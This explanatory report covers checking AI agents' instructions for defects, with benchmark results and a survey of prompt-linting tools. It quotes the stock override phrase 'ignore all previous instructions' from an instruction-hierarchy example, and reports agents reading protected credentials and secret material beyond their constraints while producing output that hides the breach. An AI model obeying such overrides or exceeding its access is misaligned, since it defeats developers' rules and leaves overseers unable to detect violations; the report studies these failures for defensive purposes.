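# Checking natural-language instructions for defects before AI agents act on them

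## What does it mean to lint an instruction?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, sending email, issuing refunds or running commands. People instruct agents in ordinary language. A developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user request. A programming team keeps an instruction file in its project, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. A company may simply give the agent its refund policy. Any of these texts can contain a faulty rule, one that leaves out something the agent needs, conflicts with another rule, refers to a tool that no longer exists, or calls for a destructive action.

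Linting an instruction means checking its text, and the files and tools it refers to, for likely faults before an agent acts on it, then showing those faults to the author. The word comes from programming, where such checks have existed for about 50 years.

### Errors and warnings in code

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can execute. On the way it checks the code against the rules of the programming language, and code that breaks a rule gets no translation. This line of Java fails:

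```java
int limit = "fifty";
```

The word `int` declares a whole number, but the text in quotation marks is a string, so the compiler stops with an error about incompatible types. The Java specification defines what is legal, so every correct compiler rejects the line.

A linter works on code that the compiler accepts. It makes static checks, meaning that it examines the text without running it, and prints warnings that the author may accept or dismiss. Here is a classic case in C:

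```c
if (confirmed = 1) {
    issue_refund(order);
}
```

In C, `=` stores a value and `==` compares two values. The programmer almost certainly meant to check whether `confirmed` equals 1, but the line sets it to 1, so every refund goes through. C allows this and the program runs. Only a linter, or a compiler with optional warnings switched on, will flag the line.

A linter raises false alarms because the patterns it flags are almost certainly mistakes, but not always. Some C programmers put an assignment inside a condition on purpose, for example to read characters until none are left, and a linter that flags the pattern flags their code too. A linter misses defects that can't be found from the code alone. Suppose the code tests `amount < 50`, but the company's policy also covers refunds of exactly £50. The code is tidy and legal, and the linter can't detect the error because the policy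 isn't in the code.

Better engineering would not remove the problem entirely, because Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out any general procedure that decides, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as ever paying the same refund twice. Any checker for such a fault must therefore either warn about some sound programs or miss some faulty ones. Most linters do some of both. *Precision* is the share of warnings that are right, and *recall* is the share of real defects that draw a warning. A linter with middling scores on both can still be worth running if reading its warnings takes less time than repairing the faults would.

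### The texts an agent acts on

A user's request is a small part of what an agent's model receives, and it comes late. The harness, the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and returns the results, puts a good deal of text before the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order of these inputs for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. InfoQ's summary of that account (2026) lists AGENTS.md among them.

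| Order | Text | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message | OpenAI, on its own servers |
| 2 | Tool definitions: what each tool does and what arguments it takes | OpenAI for its own tools, outside developers for tools that the user adds |
| 3 | Base instructions for the particular model | The Codex team, unless the user substitutes a file |
| 4 | Permissions: which folders the agent may write to, when it must ask before running a command | The Codex team, from a template |
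| 5 | Developer instructions (optional) | The user, in a personal configuration file |
| 6 | User instructions, including AGENTS.md | The user and the project's team |
| 7 | The current folder and command shell | The harness, automatically |
| 8 | The request | The user |
| 9 | Tool calls and their results, added as the work goes on | The model, and whoever wrote the files or web pages that the tools fetch |

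Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows a similar plan with more layers. Its system prompt loads first, and according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the user never sees it. The instruction files follow as a user message, from broadest to narrowest: a file from the organisation's IT department, the user's personal file, the project file that a team shares through version control, and private notes for one project. Anthropic's documentation states that the harness joins these files, so none replaces another. Files in subfolders load later, when the agent first reads something there. The model also keeps notes based on corrections it has received, and the beginning of those notes loads in every session.

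The last two kinds of text on the list are skill files and policy documents. A skill file is a packaged set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for one kind of task. At startup, Claude Code lists only a one-line description of each skill, and it loads the full text when a task calls for it. A policy document is a longer body of rules, such as a refund policy, that a developer may paste into the system prompt or leave in a file for the agent to open.

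An agent's instructions are rarely a single document that someone has read in full. They may have half a dozen authors, including some at other companies and one that is a model. A rule that makes sense in its own file can be wrong when combined with a rule from another team.

### Which instruction prevails

Developers of language models handle conflicts between these sources with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks them by authority. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI formalized the idea in 2024. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes ordinary instruction following, which is doing what a given instruction says, from the hierarchy, which determines which instruction takes precedence when sources of different priority conflict.

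OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, has the most detailed rules for deciding which instructions a model should follow. It ranks root rules (fixed by OpenAI, with no exceptions) above system messages, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then guidelines that context alone can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own. For each request, the model should gather every instruction that might apply and give each the rank of the message or section it came in. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with a higher rank, that a later message of the same rank supersedes, or that looks like a mistake. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up a maths tutor that may only give hints, and the model should keep giving hints even when a pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions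 and solve the problem.

A disagreement between two texts is therefore often not a defect, which complicates linting. The developer who restricts the tutor expects pupils to push against the restriction, and the hierarchy exists to settle such conflicts. A checker that reported every one would overwhelm its reader with warnings.

The hierarchy helps less when conflicting instructions have the same rank. OpenAI's rule about later messages applies to two separate messages, but two lines of one AGENTS.md file normally arrive in the same message. The model then has to rely on the apparent purpose of the instructions as a whole. Anthropic says that when two rules contradict each other in Claude Code, the model "may pick one arbitrarily".

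The ranks can also fail to match the authority that people hold. Codex gives the user's private configuration file the developer's rank and the team's AGENTS.md the user's rank, so on a literal reading one programmer's private preference outranks a rule that the whole team agreed on. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a handful of fixed roles cannot express the many degrees of trust among skill files, tool definitions, tiered instruction files and members of a group chat. They propose that the harness label each instruction with an explicit priority number. When they tried this on 853 tasks, with up to 12 levels of priority, the best models of spring 2026 satisfied all the winning instructions in fewer than half of the tasks. At least then, the hierarchy was an unreliable way to sort out a messy set of rules.

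### Four kinds of defect

Suppose that an online shop runs an agent which answers customers, looks up orders and pays refunds. Its instruction file contains four rules:

- **R1.** Always get the customer's confirmation before a refund.
- **R2.** Refund eligible orders under £50 at once, without asking anything.
- **R3.** Clean up old accounts every Friday.
- **R4.** Apply the limits in refunds-2024.md.

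Someone has since deleted refunds-2024.md. Each rule reads naturally enough, and a busy manager could approve the list without a second look.

An instruction is *underspecified* when it lacks information that the agent needs to do what the author wants. Sometimes the wording is ambiguous, meaning it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different actions. In R3, "clean up" could mean delete, archive or merge duplicates, and "old" could refer to the date when a customer joined or the date of their last order. Sometimes the information is absent, as with "eligible" in R2, which none of the four rules defines.

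Rules are *contradictory* when an agent cannot obey all of them in some situation that can arise. R1 and R2 conflict on an eligible order of £30, where the agent must both ask and not ask. They don't conflict on an order of £80, so a tester who tried only large orders would miss the problem. A human clerk might read R2 as an exception to R1, but the word "always" counts against that reading and nothing in the file supports it. Zhang and colleagues break such ties by telling the model to follow whichever rule comes later when two have equal priority. Under that convention, R2 wins only because it is one line lower, and swapping the lines would give the shop the opposite policy.

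A *stale* instruction was right when its author wrote it but no longer fits the code, tools or facts it describes. R4 is stale, and other rules may be affected. If the deleted file also defined "eligible", then R2 lost its meaning when the file was deleted, although nobody edited R2. R4 also identifies the file only by its name, so if a different file were later saved as refunds-2024.md, its refund limits would carry the authority of the instruction file. Documentation goes stale as easily as rules do. Anthropic has stated on one help page that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md, and on another that AGENTS.md files can load in place of CLAUDE.md. A reader cannot tell from these two statements alone which is current.

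An instruction is *dangerous* when an agent that follows it, on some reasonable reading, can do serious harm that is hard to undo. R3 is dangerous as well as underspecified, because on one reading the agent would delete customers' records every week. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives almost the same example, in which a user asks for a clean desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. For a request to clean up an email account, it recommends that the assistant offer to archive old promotions so that the user can get them back. Danger also depends on what the agent is able to do. R3 is the most dangerous line in the file if the shop's agent has a tool that deletes accounts, but it is only a nuisance if the agent can read account records and not change them.

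The four kinds overlap, and they are coarser than the list in Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, who surveyed research papers and vendors' guidelines and sorted the faults they found into six categories:

- specification and intent
- input and content
- structure and formatting
- context and memory
- performance and efficiency
- maintainability and engineering

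Underspecified and contradictory instructions fall mostly under specification and intent, where the examples include "Make it better" and "Generate test cases" with no further detail. Missing background information falls under context and memory. No single category covers stale instructions. A false statement about what a function returns is a content defect, while a correction made in one copy of a prompt but not another is a maintainability defect.

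Of the four kinds of defect, danger fits the taxonomy worst. Tian and colleagues list malicious text that an attacker slips into a prompt, requests for forbidden content, and prompts that nobody has reviewed for leaks or abuse. These all involve an adversary, a prohibited request or a secret, whereas in R3 a well-meaning manager orders something destructive in vague terms. The taxonomy can capture only the vagueness. It also covers defects that the four kinds omit, such as wasteful length, unclosed quotation marks, and instructions that lose their effect over a long conversation, which can be detected only by running the prompt. Because the taxonomy comes from literature and discussion rather than a count of faults in working prompts, it doesn't show how common each defect is.

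### How far the comparison with code holds

Instructions most resemble code in that the text exists before the run. The shop's manager can read all four rules on Thursday, before any account disappears on Friday. Teams keep project instruction files in version control, so colleagues can see who changed which line and when, and review the change as they would code. Like a program, a CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import others, up to four steps deep. Anthropic advises users to go through their files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting rules, which is linting by hand.

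Barke and Murali (2026), both programming-language researchers, make the fullest case for automated linting in *Agents as Software*. They observe that an agent's "program" is scattered across prompts, tool definitions, memory, policies and workflows, and that each piece can look harmless on its own. For example, a prompt may tell the agent to issue refunds while its tools give it no way to check whether the customer has returned the item. Neither text is wrong, but together they lead to refunds for items that were never returned. A check before deployment can expose this kind of gap while it is still easy to fix.

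They work through a refund agent much like the shop's and propose three checks. The first covers the form of each action. The tool must exist, and the amount must be above zero and no more than the order's total. The second traces where values come from, so an order number must come from the customer or an earlier lookup and not be made up by the model. The third, and most ambitious, is for consequential actions that become possible too early. No path through the workflow should lead to a payment before the agent has established that the order exists, the item has been returned and the amount is within the limits.

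For this last check, the analyser deliberately covers more situations than will occur in practice. A warning therefore means, as Barke and Murali put it, that "the configuration permits a bad execution", which may never happen. If it never does, the warning is a false alarm like the one in the C example. A shop that sells nothing under £50 would rightly dismiss a warning about R1 and R2, but a checker that has only the instruction file can't take the shop's prices into account.

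*Agents as Software* makes a good argument, but it is an agenda, with examples and no measurements. The refund checks also start from a workflow that somebody has already put into structured form, with named tools and explicit conditions. R3 is a sentence, so a person or a program would first have to convert it into that form, and most of the difficulty is probably in that step.

English has no compiler. A model responds to a badly formed paragraph instead of rejecting it, so there is no equivalent of a Java compiler error, which nobody can dispute. A checker can only warn of likely faults, as a linter does, and its warnings can be dismissed. No specification fixes the meaning of "old" or "eligible" the way the C standard fixes the meaning of `=`. Barke and Murali give the example of a cooking agent that must not use rotten food. A fallible model may have to decide whether a particular tomato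 is rotten, so two checks of the same rule can give different results.

They name two further assumptions that programmers take for granted but that don't hold for agents. Source code normally doesn't change while it runs, but an agent may rewrite its own memory, plans or instructions during a task, and it is then no longer acting on the text that was checked. A single run can also produce different logs, depending on what the monitor's developers chose to record and when, so one log may show a violation that another doesn't.

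A C program means the same thing this year as last, but the effect of a prompt depends on the model, and vendors replace models every few months. Tian and colleagues therefore define a defect as a failure that someone observes in a specified setting, with a particular model, context limit and standards of acceptance, and they want the taxonomy to carry version numbers. Read strictly, this means a static check can only predict defects, not find them. The definition suits faults like "clean up", because whether that phrase misleads an agent depends a great deal on the agent. It is less suited to faults that occur with any model. The deleted file is gone for every model, and no model can both ask and not ask about the £30 order.

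Better models will need fewer instructions, but checks will still be useful because some ambiguities can't be resolved by reasoning alone. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some rules in earlier versions of its specification compensated for weaker models. One advised showing working before answering a hard calculation, which newer models do without being told. But OpenAI also holds that intelligence alone isn't enough for a model to know which trade-offs to make, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more on their own. In the shop example, a very clever agent could list every possible meaning of R3 and estimate the odds of each. It still could not deduce whether the shop wants £30 refunds paid without asking, because R1 and R2 give opposite answers and perhaps nobody at the shop has decided.

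## How much harm do defective instructions do?

The damage depends mostly on which part of the instruction is defective. When the goal is vague, the agent often fails to produce what the author wanted, and the author can see that. When the instruction omits a rule about what the agent may touch, the agent tends to break that rule while finishing the job, and the finished work looks fine.

The most detailed measurements come from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adapts 48 practical tasks from two existing benchmarks. The tasks include setting permissions on a shared folder, transcribing audio and reporting on a website's access logs. Each task has one complete version and six degraded ones. In each degraded version, one of three parts is either ambiguous or missing: the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (which files, data and tools it should use) or the constraints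 (what it may access and do).

Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Automatic evaluators scored each run on *completion* and *compliance*. Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means the log of its actions shows no breach of the task's constraints. A run succeeds only if it passes both. The table also gives the average number of tokens per run. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and vendors charge for them.

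| Version of the task | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 |
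| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context cut it by 51.3 points and added about 66,600 tokens to a run, probably because agents searched for and compared possible sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0 points.

Missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information in all three cases. It sometimes reduced token use too, but only because agents did less. The median run with no goal used 58,400 tokens, against 91,100 with an ambiguous goal, and 99% of the runs that used fewer than 58,400 tokens completed nothing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) also deleted or blurred details in working tasks, and report in *LHAW* that blurring details can do more harm than deleting them. A phrase like "the file" often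 led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas an obvious gap might have prompted a question. The results may differ because nobody answered questions in AM-Bench, so agents there gained nothing by noticing a gap.

Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates on the complete tasks and the two lowest across the degraded ones.

### What the compliance score measures

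The evaluators judged every run against the constraints in the complete version of the instructions, including constraints the agent had never seen. An agent that opened a file it hadn't been told to leave alone therefore counted as non-compliant. The 73-point fall measures the effect of omitting a rule or stating it vaguely, and is not evidence that agents disobey. When agents had the complete instructions, they complied 98.7% of the time.

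In one task, the researchers both deleted rules and encouraged the agent to do what those rules had forbidden. The agent must find three meeting slots for a customer review and draft the invitation. The complete version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the tool that fetches the packet warns that it "exposes protected credentials and is not needed". The version without constraints removes the prohibition and the warning, and adds a line encouraging the agent to use any validation material that appears useful. An agent that opens the packet is therefore doing what the request suggests. The guidelines for preparing the other tasks allowed similar additions, so the success rate of zero is partly a result of the design. It does not measure how often an ordinary prompt with one forgotten rule would lead to a breach.

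The results for defective goals need the same caution. In another task, the agent should count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the ambiguous version, the agent should submit "a suitable summary" of the file, but the evaluator still checks for the line count, so an agent that submits a sensible paragraph fails. The version with no goal identifies the file and lists some prohibitions but contains no request. Agents still completed 13.8% of tasks with no goal, which is surprising.

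AM-Bench measures how far an agent's actions differ from what the prompt's author meant. That is the right measure for judging a linter, because the author cares about getting the intended result, not about whose fault a failure was. But the size of each effect depends on how badly the researchers damaged the text. They also planted every defect, so the results can't show how often prompts in real use contain one.

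### What a question could recover

An agent that notices a gap can ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimated how much this would help by giving each run that asked a question the score it might have had with complete instructions. Let *J* be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it did not, let *C* be 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task. The estimated success of the run is then

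(1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*.

The estimate does not change the results of runs in which the agent asked no question. When the goal was missing, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs, and estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, they asked in only 4.9% of runs, and estimated success rises from zero to 3.2%. For the other four versions, it rises by between 3 and 10 percentage points.

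The estimate is generous because it assumes that the agent gets a complete answer and then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. It also includes no penalty for rules the agent broke before asking. But it counts only the questions these agents asked, and how often they asked depended heavily on the harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs on the degraded tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

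In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software projects from jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave the agent an incomplete request. In some runs, the agent could question a second model, which played the client and answered from the full requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6% of projects when it had no client to ask, 49% when it had a client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. A smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions.

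The prompt told these agents to ask about critical details, so the experiment shows how much answers help but gives little evidence about whether agents would ask unprompted. A later section covers when they should ask. The last two figures are the important ones for checking instructions beforehand, because they show that GPT-5.6 Luna did 26 points better with a complete brief than with a conversation about an incomplete one. Some of that gap comes from failing to ask the right question and some from misunderstanding the reply, since every model tested misread a few requirements that the client had fully explained.

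### Breaches that nobody sees

A visible failure is already a kind of check. If the online shop's agent receives a vague request and returns nothing useful, the manager notices and rewrites the request, having paid for one wasted run. A linter would have saved that money and perhaps an hour.

Now suppose the manager forgot to write R1, the rule that the agent must get a customer's confirmation before a refund. The agent pays refunds promptly and the queue gets shorter, so the manager has no reason to look at the file again. The agent keeps paying refunds without confirmation every day until a customer complains.

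An agent's output may not show that the agent broke the rules. In one AM-Bench task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs 12 times, six times from complete instructions and six times from instructions with ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, but in five of the runs the agent had broken the access rules, in some cases by reading secret material.

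Unnoticed errors can also spread into later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average, but only 39% without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. These mistakes came from the agents, not from faulty instructions, but agents would also build on work that violates an unwritten rule.

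Checking after the run doesn't solve the problem, because that check also needs the rule. Huang and colleagues could count breaches because they had kept the complete version of every task. A shop that never wrote R1 down has nothing to compare the agent's log with, and a reviewer who reads the log will see ordinary refunds. The agent is also unlikely to raise the matter, since agents rarely asked about missing constraints. The case for checking beforehand is therefore stronger for silent breaches than for visible failures, even though visible failures may be more common. The author would soon find out about a visible failure without the check.

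A linter can't supply a missing rule, but it can detect signs that one is missing. If an agent has a tool for paying refunds and no line in the file covers confirmation or limits, the linter can flag the gap so that the author can add the rule if the omission wasn't deliberate. This fails when the damaged text makes sense by itself. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34 that loses its age range and becomes a request for all users, which contains nothing for a linter to flag. They set aside 18 of 233 degraded office tasks because agents reliably completed a different but valid task.

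### Gaps that models fill correctly

Many omissions from prompts do no harm. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gathered 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that each stated only half of the requirements for a job. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and lowest for requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts without being told, so many of the lines developers write are probably redundant.

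The results on agent tasks are less encouraging. In the same 233 degraded office tasks, Pu and colleagues found that agents inferred the missing detail every time in 15, sometimes in 54 and never in 146. But the selection favoured details that a model had rated as critical and hard to guess, which would keep the number of harmless gaps low.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether AI agents meet expectations that most people wouldn't think to state. In one of the 205 simulated iPhone scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence*, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods to listen to a podcast. The agent should connect them, but also switch the sound to mono and centre the balance, so that each listener hears everything through one earbud. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the unstated expectations in 48.3% of scenarios. This figure understates what the models could do, because the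 researchers discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed. Newer models may well do better.

A linter should not ignore a gap just because the current model fills it, since the next model may not. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. When the version changed, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, between May and August 2024, the model was 48% less likely to write skimmable text unless the prompt asked for it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found similar swings in later models. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of their scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Authors who rely on a model's good guesses should therefore retest them whenever the model changes.

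### The cost of writing more

Writing down every requirement can also cause errors, because a model may follow each one less reliably when there are many. The two models that Yang and colleagues tested followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3 to 79.7%. These are 2024 models, and current ones probably handle longer lists. But when the researchers used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state, Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate with prompts little more than half as long. A linter that required a sentence for every possible gap could therefore make an instruction worse.

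Project instruction files raise the same issue in everyday use. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. They compared runs with no file, with a file that a model had generated and, for the second group, with the developers' own. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first group and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences from having no file was statistically significant. The cost did change. Generated files made runs 20% to 23% more expensive, and the developers' files added about 19% on average across the four agents. (The paper gives 19% as the maximum, but its own cost table puts the rise for GPT-5.2 above 40%.)

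The agents had not ignored the files. They ran more tests, searched more of the code and used the tools that the files recommended. They used one such tool, `uv`, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. Agents that follow correct instructions this readily will presumably follow outdated ones too, although Gloaguen and colleagues did not plant any faults to test this.

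Two features of the experiment limit what their null result shows. Many of the original task descriptions in the lesser-known projects were too vague to test, so a model rewrote them in detail before the experiment, which left little for an instruction file to add. The score also came from tests of whether the code worked, so an agent could pass even if it ignored a team's conventions or opened something it should have left alone. AM-Bench suggests that these are the failures an omitted rule causes.

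A smaller follow-up with newer agents, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), had a similar result. Across 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks, it found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness, though a study of that size could easily miss a moderate one. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agent had made an engineering mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. One line did seem to help, a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner.

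## Which defects can fixed rules and lists of warning signs catch?

Fixed rules work best on references to things that don't exist, such as a deleted file or an unknown tool. They can also flag vague wording, but with many false alarms. They miss most contradictions, because two instructions can conflict without containing any suspicious words. These checks don't use a language model, so they are fast and give the same answer every time.

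### Requirements smells

Software engineers dealt with defects in natural-language instructions long before prompts existed. A company that orders software describes what it wants in a requirements specification, usually in ordinary language. A vague sentence in the specification can lead to the wrong product or to a dispute about whether the supplier has delivered. In the 1990s, NASA's ARM tool counted how often words from a fixed list appeared in such documents.

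Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, named this kind of suspicious wording a *requirements smell*. The term comes from "code smell", which programmers use for a visible symptom, such as duplicated code, that suggests a deeper problem. A requirements smell occurs at a specific place in the text and can be found by a specific method, but a person still has to decide whether it does any harm. The smells come from ISO 29148, an international standard for writing requirements. Four of them matter most for instructions to agents.

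| Smell | Example | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous adverb or adjective | The quality is "too low" | How low is too low |
| Loophole | "As far as possible", the system checks its inputs | When it may skip the check |
| Open-ended term | "Sufficient" measurement accuracy | What accuracy would be enough |
| Vague pronoun | Services for applications, "which" must communicate with controllers | Whether "which" means the services or the applications |

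Some tools also look for passive verbs with no actor. "The refund must be approved" doesn't tell an agent who should approve it.

Smella, a tool built by Femmer and colleagues, splits a document into separate requirements and labels each word with its grammatical role and dictionary form. It then compares the words with its lists and grammatical patterns, and marks any match as a spell checker would. The researchers checked 616 of its warnings by hand, on German-language specifications from three companies and a group of students. Precision averaged 59% across the smells. It was 96% for subjective words such as "user friendly", but only about 25% for vague pronouns, because German grammar often leaves just one noun that the pronoun could refer to. Comparatives also led to false warnings, because phrases such as "If the system takes more than 1 second to respond" contain a comparative but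 are exact.

Recall averaged 82%, which is the share of the smells found by a human reader, using the same definitions, that Smella also found. It doesn't measure how many real defects the tool would catch. To investigate that, Femmer and colleagues examined ten reviews in which students had recorded 381 defects. The smells pointed to some sentences that were hard to understand, to "should" where the writer meant "must", and to targets that nobody could measure. The remaining defects had no smell. The researchers didn't count how many defects were in each group because they doubted that student work was typical.

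Other classic tools had similar or worse precision. SREE's designers used large word lists to avoid missing any defects, and its precision was 66% to 68%. Another tool's warnings about weak words were right only 12% of the time. Tuning seems to help. According to *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (2024), researchers who refined their patterns several times reached 83% precision and 85% recall on 1,866 railway requirements.

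These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on who decides whether a warning is right. Femmer and colleagues describe a tool that its developers scored against two answer keys. Its precision was 97% against a key based mostly on the written guidelines behind the tool, and 34% against a key made up of passages that people had highlighted as ambiguous. The first figure shows that the tool applied its rules correctly, but the second is closer to what an author wants to know, which is how often a warning points to a passage that readers find ambiguous.

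*On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (2025) treats it as an open question whether wording that causes problems for engineers also causes problems for language models. A model may easily resolve an ambiguous pronoun but guess wrongly what "old accounts" means.

### How a prompt linter works

Prompt linters apply the same method to system prompts, instruction files and skill files. Three open-source examples are agnix, promptproof and lintlang (2026). A typical check has five steps:

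1. The linter identifies the type of file and splits it into parts, such as the metadata at the top, the headings, the lines of instructions and any blocks of sample code. promptproof's wording rules skip sample code, because an earlier version raised false alarms about text that was only an example.
2. It compares each line with a list of patterns. agent-sh's *PE-004*, the agnix rule for ambiguous instructions, flags "Usually format output as JSON" and "Include tests if possible".
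3. It looks for the files and tools that the text names. agent-sh's *REF-001* raises a warning when a line refers the agent to `@docs/nonexistent-file.md` and the project has no such file. Another agnix rule flags unknown tool names in a skill file.
4. It measures length. In promptproof's sample report, a skill file of about 7,200 tokens is 44% over its budget of 5,000.
5. It prints each warning with the file, the line and the code of the rule, and a team can choose to block any change that triggers one.

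The patterns in the second step are usually regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. A simplified one for vague wording might be:

```
\b(usually|sometimes|if possible|when appropriate)\b
```

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word and `|` means "or". The pattern matches those four phrases wherever they occur, whatever the rest of the sentence means.

Most rules concern form. agent-sh's *Rules Reference* lists 157 rules from an early version of agnix, and only four of them are under "Prompt Engineering". Many of the others check that metadata is present and valid, or that a name contains no double hyphens. Google's Fuchsia operating-system project uses *Skill Linter* to check its skill files, but only for form. The linter limits names to 64 characters, for example, and wraps lines at 80. These checks are useful because an agent may never load a skill with a broken description,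 but a file can pass all of them and still contain an instruction to delete the wrong accounts.

Following a linter's advice can also change what a rule means. The *PE-004* page replaces three vague lines with "Always format output as JSON" and "Never skip test execution". But whoever wrote "include tests if possible" may have known that some changes can't be tested, and the correction drops the third line, about running a code linter when appropriate. promptproof is more careful and automatically repairs only phrases with one obvious correction, such as "in order to", leaving vague rules for the author to clarify.

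Neither a tool's existence nor the length of its rule list is evidence that its warnings are right. agnix has grown to 454 rules, but its package page gives no precision or recall. Every new promptproof rule needs two tests, one with text that must trigger it and one with text that must not. Passing these tests shows that the rule's pattern works as written, but not that the wording it flags misleads agents.

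A single overall score can be worse than no score, because it can hide a critical defect. A sample report in lintlang's documentation gives a file 92 out of 100 even though one of its tools has no description, which the report marks as critical. The documentation suggests blocking files that score below 80, so this one would pass. The page for *System prompt linter*, a small browser tool, at least warns users that a clean result doesn't mean the prompt works.

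### The four refund rules

A linter will catch R4's reference to the deleted refunds-2024.md if it recognises the file name, but it may not. The example on the *REF-001* page puts an `@` before the path, and another agnix rule covers links, but R4 contains a bare file name. Even if the linter flags the missing file, the warning won't show that R2 may have lost its definition of "eligible" when the file was deleted.

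A linter would flag R3, "Clean up old accounts every Friday", only if its list happened to include "old" or "clean up". "Old" is an ordinary adjective, so a list that included it would also flag harmless lines such as "Never edit the old invoices". "Clean up" is more dangerous but less likely to be on a list. Even if the linter flagged R3, it would only report a vague term, as it would for "format the reply nicely", without indicating that R3 could make the shop lose its customer records.

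Fixed rules and lists of warning signs miss the conflict between R1 and R2. R1 contains "always", the word agnix's corrected example uses, and R2 is direct and mostly specific. To find the conflict, a checker must recognise that getting confirmation involves asking, and that an eligible order of £30 falls under both R1 and R2. Someone could write a pattern for these two sentences, but it would not catch conflicts worded differently.

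Patterns can find narrower conflicts. agent-sh's *XP-004* raises a warning when CLAUDE.md gives commands for `npm` and AGENTS.md gives the same commands for `pnpm`, a rival JavaScript package installer. lintlang gives a score for "instruction conflict", but it calculates the score from the number of negative instructions and the lack of any stated priority, without comparing one rule with another. Negative instructions are a poor sign of trouble. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners, who said they changed their rules mainly to correct an AI system's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. lintlang's score therefore penalizes the kind of rule that developers usually add to correct errors.

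A broader check searches for pairs of opposing phrases. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) searched 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed from commercial products. They found that 286 contained language asking for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 contained language both for and against asking clarifying questions. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the prompts contradict themselves. A prompt can reasonably ask for short chat replies and thorough reports. Determining whether a prompt contradicts itself means comparing what its rules require, which the next section covers.

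### Warnings on real prompts

Patsakis and colleagues also ran PromptLint, another rule-based linter, on all 407 prompts. It flagged over-long sentences in 95% of them, vague quantifiers in 87%, inconsistent terminology in 81% and weak or passive phrasing in 78%. Many of these prompts come from products in daily use, so the flagged wording can't make a prompt unusable. A warning that appears on nearly every prompt also can't help an author decide which ones to repair.

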